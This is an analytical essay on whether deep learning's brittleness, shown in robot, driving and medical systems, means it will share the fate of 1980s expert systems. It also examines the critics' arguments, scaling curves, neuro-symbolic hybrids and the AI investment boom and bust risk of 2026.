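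The first shift should have made no difference, because the researchers removed only road users whom human annotators had judged irrelevant. The unfamiliar layouts were mostly simple, straight roads, yet the position errors grew. The models got moderately worse in each case but did not come close to collapsing. The higher collision rate in risky scenes is more worrying, because predictions matter most in those scenes.

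Risky scenes may be harder even for a model that has trained on them. The simplest of the five models, which saw neither the map nor other road users, provides a partial check. Its position error rose by only 3 percent in risky scenes, compared with 8 to 21 percent for the others. The models were research versions trained on a small share of the available data, so their errors don't show how Waymo's own software would perform.

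The relative change can also be misleading. AutoBot, the smallest of the four main models, had the largest relative increase in predicted collisions in risky scenes, from 2.2 to 3.2 percent. Wayformer, which was usually the most accurate at predicting positions, went from 5.2 to 6.6 percent, so AutoBot's rate was still less than half of Wayformer's.

### Robots that reach for missing objects

Newer robots use a policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on simulated tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. In ordinary trials, the policies succeeded 63.8 to 98.5 percent of the time. When the researchers changed something before the robot started, such as the camera angle or the position of an object, success rates fell to between 33.9 and 71.2 percent. When they changed something during the task, success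 rates ranged from 35.3 to 81.8 percent.

In some of the failures, robots made the same grasping movement after the researchers had taken the object away. They moved in almost the same way when the instruction consisted of meaningless symbols, and they reached for the place where an object had usually been during training. This looks like shortcut learning, since a robot can pick up an object without locating it if the object is always in the same place. The researchers caution that these examples don't prove that the policies had memorised their movements.

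Weaknesses also combined badly. A policy called π0.5 succeeded 70 percent of the time with one change and 92.5 percent with another. If the two caused failures independently, it should have managed both together about 65 percent of the time:

0.70 × 0.925 ≈ 0.65

It scored 12.5 percent. All five policies in this experiment scored between 9 and 13 percent on the three hardest combinations. With eight test tasks, a policy could score 12.5 percent by completing one task every time and never completing the other seven. The similar scores could reflect a shared weakness, or the combined changes may have made some tasks nearly impossible.

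Extra training helped with some changes much more than others. The researchers trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks and tested it on different tasks with the same kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9 to 70.1 percent. Success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 percent when there was an obstacle in the way, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 percent when the camera was changed.

### What the successful deployments had in common

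The most successful deployments had a narrow task. Breast screening uses images of one part of the body, taken from a standard set of angles, and Waymo chooses which streets its cars drive on. A household robot, by contrast, has to handle whatever people leave on the table.

They also had someone who measured the results and could act on them. The researchers who ran Google's breast screening system in British clinics noticed the shift because they compared its live scores with the scores they expected. Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals before outsiders published a proper test of it, and Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the model in August 2025. Local retraining probably contributed to the second version's better results, but the design had changed too, so we can't tell how much.

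The hardest feature to copy is having people to fall back on. This works well in breast screening because a mammogram can wait for a radiologist, and a radiologist reads every image whatever the program's score. Doctors also backed up the Epic model, as they would have backed up MYCIN, but an alert system can't direct a doctor's attention to the patients it misses. On the road, there may not be enough time for a person to step in.

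A machine can sometimes gain that time by stopping. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested making robots pause after a disturbance. With the pause, four of the five policies succeeded 19 to 28 percentage points more often, but the fifth's success rate fell by 16 points. Stopping is not always safe on a road either. The Waymo cars that stopped during the power cut blocked the junctions, although the Cruise car should have stayed where it was.

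## Whether the comparison with symbolic AI holds

The argument that deep learning will share the fate of expert systems has four steps:

1. Expert systems were brittle.
2. Brittleness brought their industry down.
3. Deep learning is brittle in the same relevant way.
4. Deep learning therefore faces the same end.

MYCIN's advice on cholera clearly shows the brittleness of an expert system. The evidence that brittleness caused the collapse is much weaker, since Gill's survey found mainly managerial problems. Brittleness probably hurt the industry mostly indirectly, by making the systems expensive to maintain and keeping their market small. So even if deep learning is brittle in exactly the same way, its industry won't necessarily collapse.

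Critics rarely set out all four steps. Most argue that the two technologies fail in similar ways, then warn of an AI winter for a slightly different reason, which is that brittle products fall short of the promises that attracted funding.

### What the critics argue

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten weaknesses of the technique, including its need for huge amounts of data and the difficulty of building dependable products with it. He traced many of them to one problem, that neural networks do well on cases within the range of their training examples but badly on cases outside it.

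His simplest evidence came from experiments in 1997. He trained small networks to repeat a number written in binary, using only even numbers. The networks could repeat some even numbers they had not seen before, but they failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network answered 14:

15 = 1111

14 = 1110

Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last digit of the right answer was always 0 during training, and the network learned to put a 0 there. It learned nothing about the last digit of the input, because training changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and this input was always 0. A person who sees 2, 4 and 12 come back unchanged expects 15 to come back unchanged too, but copying the other digits and writing a final 0 fits the same examples equally well.

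Adding more units or layers didn't help. The experiment is good evidence that a bigger network can't compensate for gaps in its training data. It is weaker evidence about the effect of broader training data, which later contributed the most to CLIP's robustness.

Marcus called another AI winter one of the biggest risks of AI hype. He thought driverless cars might cause one if they proved unsafe or never became fully autonomous. He did not want researchers to abandon deep learning, which he compared to a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and pliers.

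Mitchell wrote in 2021 that "the AI cycle of springs and winters is likely to continue". She blamed the cycle on overconfidence caused by several fallacies, such as treating every success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. In her account, brittleness eventually exposes this overconfidence.

Brachman and Levesque argue that expert systems and deep learning both lack common sense to fall back on. They point out that people do most things by routine, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. When something unusual happens, people use past experience to explain it quickly or choose what to do next, and they stop for careful analysis only if that fails. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, it was following a routine and had nothing that could interrupt it.

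Senator makes the most direct comparison with expert systems, but he doesn't predict that deep learning will end the same way. He describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, people see that their inflated expectations won't be met, and the money disappears, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology can't do and use it as one component of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but he doesn't rule out explosion.

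### Why others doubt the comparison

*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Thomas Haigh's 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, compares the two periods. Haigh took AI classes in the early 1990s, when every computer science course used toy problems. The database methods he learned were small versions of ones that worked in real businesses, but the AI methods would have failed in serious use. In the 2010s, by contrast, neural networks exceeded expectations in one application after another, and large technology companies used them across their products.

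Haigh doubts the comparison even though he is critical of language models and found ChatGPT unreliable in his own tests. He changed a word or two in the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game show contestant should switch doors, so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six of his versions, including one in which the host had already revealed the car. Those tests are now old, but models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question instead of the one they were asked, as some did on Humanity's First Exam.

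Researchers who expect larger models to keep reducing failures have a different objection. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models predicted text better in a regular way as they grew. If N is the number of weights and nothing else holds the model back, its prediction error is roughly proportional to:

N^(−0.076)

Increasing the number of weights tenfold multiplies the error by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a reduction of 16 percent. Another tenfold increase reduces the remaining error by another 16 percent. On this curve, each improvement requires many more weights than the last, but the error keeps falling. Nobody found a comparable curve for expert systems, and XCON became harder to improve as it grew.

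Marcus replied in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that the scaling curve was only an observed pattern that might not continue. He also cited signs that larger models were no longer improving much at reasoning and common sense. Those signs were misleading, since later models became much better at reasoning. But he was right to distinguish prediction from what users need. The Princeton researchers found that agents' reliability had risen much more slowly than their accuracy, and a scaling curve for average error doesn't guarantee good performance on kinds of cases missing from the data.

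### The two technologies point by point

| | Expert systems | Deep learning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How coverage grows | Engineers interview specialists and write rules | Developers add data and training |
| Upkeep | Staff edit individual rules, and an edit can disturb others | Developers retrain the model, which can cover many new cases at once but can also weaken old abilities |
| Breadth | One narrow task per system | Often many tasks per model |
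| Hardware | Lisp machines from small companies, then ordinary computers | Mass-produced chips from some of the world's largest companies |
| Detecting its own limits | Could report that no rule matched, but not that the rules were unsuitable | Can report low confidence, but often gives wrong answers with high confidence |
| Who pays | Governments, defence contractors and other large companies | Technology companies, investors, lenders and a large number of customers |

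Deep learning and symbolic AI are most alike in failing without warning. McCarthy's original definition of brittleness also included being hard to extend, and in this they differ a great deal. Digital had to pay for every new rule in XCON, and the rules were useless to anyone who didn't configure Digital's computers. The developer of a language model can spread the cost of training over everyone who uses it. If training costs $1 billion and the model has 100 million paying customers, the cost is $10 per customer.

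Extending a network can still be hard when examples are rare or the fix has to be exact. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin even after the company changed the software to prevent it. An engineer could at least have read a faulty rule in XCON, though finding the right correction might have taken much longer.

Hardware also affects the two industries differently. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes the crash of the expert systems market to specialised hardware that couldn't compete with cheap desktop computers. That explains the end of the Lisp machine makers better than the later decline in software. Deep learning took off on graphics chips that companies such as Nvidia had developed for video games, so a mass market had already paid for much of their development. A cheaper chip could still ruin today's chip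 makers, but it would make the models less expensive to run.

Whether deep learning is brittle "in the same relevant way" therefore depends on who is making the comparison. The similarity matters most to a hospital, because a confident wrong answer from either technology can harm a patient. An investor has more reason to care about the difference in breadth. Feigenbaum thought narrowness had kept the market for expert systems small, and a model that can write code, translate letters and summarise contracts doesn't have that problem.

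### Combining networks with rules

Marcus's remedy is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In Nautilus, he gives four main reasons for it. First, much of the world's knowledge is already in symbolic form, and relearning it all from examples is wasteful. Second, deep learning struggled even with arithmetic. Third, symbols allow exact calculation and formal proof that a program is correct. Fourth, engineers have trouble working out why a neural network gave a particular answer.

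The even-number experiment shows why symbols are attractive. A programmer can write f(x) = x, and the rule works for 15 as well as for 14, because x stands for any number. Marcus also cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise the layout. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one.

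Some celebrated systems were already hybrids. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, used neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, while a conventional search program worked through possible continuations. Current language models often write and run code, and mathematicians use the proof assistant Lean to check proofs the models produce. Marcus's supporters can point out that the checking is symbolic, though supporters of scaling can reply that a network did the hard part by finding the proof.

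A symbolic component can only reason about what it receives. Suppose a car always obeys a rule against entering closed ramps, but relies on a neural network to report whether a ramp is closed. If the network misses the sign, the rule isn't triggered and the car enters the ramp. Most wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misread images, which better logic would not have corrected. Hybrids are therefore most promising for problems that people or networks can reliably translate into symbols, such as mathematics and software.

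Adding knowledge may not be enough either. Brachman and Levesque call earlier common-sense programs "fact calculators", which draw conclusions when a user supplies facts and asks for an answer. The user has to notice that something is wrong and decide which facts matter. They make the same criticism of hybrids that simply attach a larger collection of facts to a neural network, and argue that researchers should study how a system could notice problems and choose the relevant facts itself.

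### How past forecasts turned out

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus found in 2022 that it had not replaced any radiologists. By 2026 Google's system had found more cancers in stored British mammograms than the first radiologist to read them, so Hinton was closer to right about reading mammograms than about replacing radiologists. In the Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every image.

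Marcus was wrong that deep learning was about to stop improving. He wrote in 2018 that it "may well be approaching a wall", and he published the Nautilus article eight months before ChatGPT came out. To show how far language models were from common sense, he described asking GPT-3 to continue a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. Four years after the article, models were completing software tasks that take people a day or more. His concern about high-stakes uses held up better, since robots and medical programs still fail when conditions change.

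Companies' own forecasts have been worse. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies since 1956, collected 239 public promises with a target year. Companies kept about 10 percent of them on time, including 6 of the 95 about self-driving cars. The promises still unmet had typically already taken 3.7 times as long as promised. Some of these technologies eventually arrive, as Waymo's taxis did, but long after the promised dates that helped companies raise money.

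Predictions of an AI winter have a mixed record too. Drew McDermott's 1984 scenario largely came true within about five years, although he had thought it unlikely. Marcus's 2018 warning had a condition that later events partly met. Mitchell notes that carmakers and journalists had promised self-driving cars for 2020, including a million from Tesla, and none of these predictions came true. But funding for AI continued. Mitchell gave no date for the next winter, so nobody can yet say she was wrong, but the largest boom in the field's history began the year after her paper. In October 2021, IEEE Spectrum reported "scant evidence" of a coming fizzle, and none came in the next few years.

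These cases count against the idea that broken promises reliably cause an AI winter. Huxiu's study suggests why they often don't. Funding fell by 86 percent in two years for business automation and by 67 percent for computer vision, but investors mostly moved their money to another kind of AI, and total private investment never halved for long.

Investors who left computer vision could move their money to language models, but such shifts may protect the field less in future. According to Huxiu, the two most valuable companies account for 49 percent of the sector's valuation. If investors lose confidence in the companies that build the largest models, they may find no other part of AI big enough to take their money.

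### Customers, losses and debt in late 2026

The best regular measure of AI adoption in America is the Census Bureau's business survey. The share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in late September and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7 percent over the latest six surveys, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Figures from before November 2025 are much lower, partly because the Bureau then counted only AI that helped produce goods or services, whereas it now counts AI used in any business function.

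Other surveys give higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September. Its data appear to come from Ramp, a business payments company whose customers may adopt new software sooner than most businesses.

Widespread use doesn't necessarily mean large benefits. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

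Senator describes a similar disappointment with expert systems. A program that diagnosed diseases didn't save doctors much time, because diagnosis is a small part of their job. The newer survey shows that a product can spread quickly before its customers can measure a benefit. It covers years when the models were much weaker, so it can't show what the models of late 2026 will do.

The companies that build the models have real revenue but very high costs. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 per dollar of revenue. Some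 of that money pays for research and future models, so the figures don't show that OpenAI loses money on each answer.

Lenders are now exposed as well as shareholders. In November the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (quoted in Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). In a circular deal, a chip maker might invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. This makes both companies look healthier than they would if the AI company had to raise the money elsewhere, and trouble at one quickly spreads to the other. The International Monetary Fund counted 14 such deals in October, according to *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng.

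According to the same article, Microsoft, Google and Amazon earn large profits from other businesses and could survive a poor return on AI, whereas many internet companies of the late 1990s had no profits. Symbolics and IntelliCorp also had little income outside AI. OpenAI is more vulnerable than the cloud companies because AI is its whole business.

### A financial bust without a technical failure

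Share prices had already fallen sharply by late November. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), a Wall Street Journal column, compares drops from the year's high with those in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. Nvidia had fallen 48 percent, compared with 62 percent in 2000, and Intel 64 percent, compared with 60 percent. *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) reports that a record net 38 percent of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey said companies were investing too much in AI.

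None of this is evidence that the models have stopped working. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) calls AI a remarkable technology but doubts that the companies paying for it will capture enough of the benefits to recover what they have spent. Competition could have this effect, because if several companies offer similar models, prices fall and most of the gain goes to customers.

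Haigh concludes that investors in AI will surely be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype, and his column gives two precedents. Railways transformed America in the nineteenth century, but European investors paid for far too many of them, and J.P. Morgan made a fortune by buying up the struggling companies cheaply. Cisco, which made networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By 2025 it was no longer in the top 50, although its sales and profits had grown.

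*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that, of about 200 technology booms that required large physical construction, three in four ended in such a bust. Share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. Past busts usually came after companies had built ahead of demand. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, but that it must grow by 64 percent a year to cover those committed for the next two years. An industry with satisfied customers could therefore still go bust because its sales grew by only 40 percent a year.

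Changes in use and in what customers pay help to distinguish the two kinds of failure. If customers are leaving because the models are too unreliable, use should fall even if prices stay the same. If investors paid too much, share prices should fall while use keeps rising, as happened in America in the autumn of 2026. The test is imperfect because many customers pay less than the full cost of what they use, so higher prices after a bust could drive some of them away from a product that works well.

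Brittleness could still contribute to a financial bust. A company that has to check every answer saves less money and will pay less for the model, and a business that can't trust an agent to issue refunds alone will buy fewer agents. Brittleness would then reduce the revenue that lenders are counting on without making the product useless, which resembles the indirect role it probably played in the 1980s.

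A bust would also affect research, whatever its cause. Most AI research in the 1980s depended on government money, while companies now pay for much of the most expensive work. If these companies could no longer borrow, they might cancel large training runs even if earlier ones had succeeded.

### How rival camps use the history of AI winters

Symbolic AI and neural network researchers competed for the same funding for decades, and each side has used the other's failures as an argument. After Minsky and Papert criticized perceptrons in 1969, neural networks gradually disappeared from mainstream AI. By the 1980s, AI textbooks no longer discussed them, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, another column by Haigh. Hinton, arguing for neural networks, later told European Union leaders that putting more money into symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake", like investing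 in petrol engines in the age of electric cars.

Writers often explain the collapse of expert systems in a way that matches the remedy they prefer. Mitchell, like Brachman and Levesque, wants more research on understanding and common sense, and emphasises that the programs lacked both. Senator, who urges researchers to be careful about their claims, emphasises inflated expectations. Each account may be partly right, but any one alone gives too simple an idea of what an AI winter requires.

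The history of the 1970s is even easier to adapt to an argument. In 2018, Marcus warned of a repeat of the winter that "devastated the field" after the Lighthill report, a 1973 British review, which he summarized as finding AI too brittle, narrow and superficial for practical use. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) describes the report's central complaint as combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) describes Lighthill's report and a 1966 American report as mostly targeting neural networks, but the American report was about machine translation.

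Haigh doubts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Haigh's lecture slides. Even if some programmes lost money, a field whose main society nearly tripled in size was hardly devastated.

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar define a "winter regime" as one in which at least two of three limits apply at once: the models can't represent the solution, finding it takes too much computing, or there is too little data to learn it reliably. They say that such limits did not cause the winters by themselves. The definition can help explain why a method stalls, but it can't predict when investors will leave, since expert systems faced much the same technical limits during their boom as during their collapse.

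In the winter after that collapse, attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, and grants became harder to get. Yet Haigh's *Between the Booms* also describes those years as a time when researchers lost faith in the dominant methods and tried others. In 1996 the company NCR began using a neural network from Bell Labs to read the numbers on cheques. Its builders included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award with Hinton for their work on deep learning.
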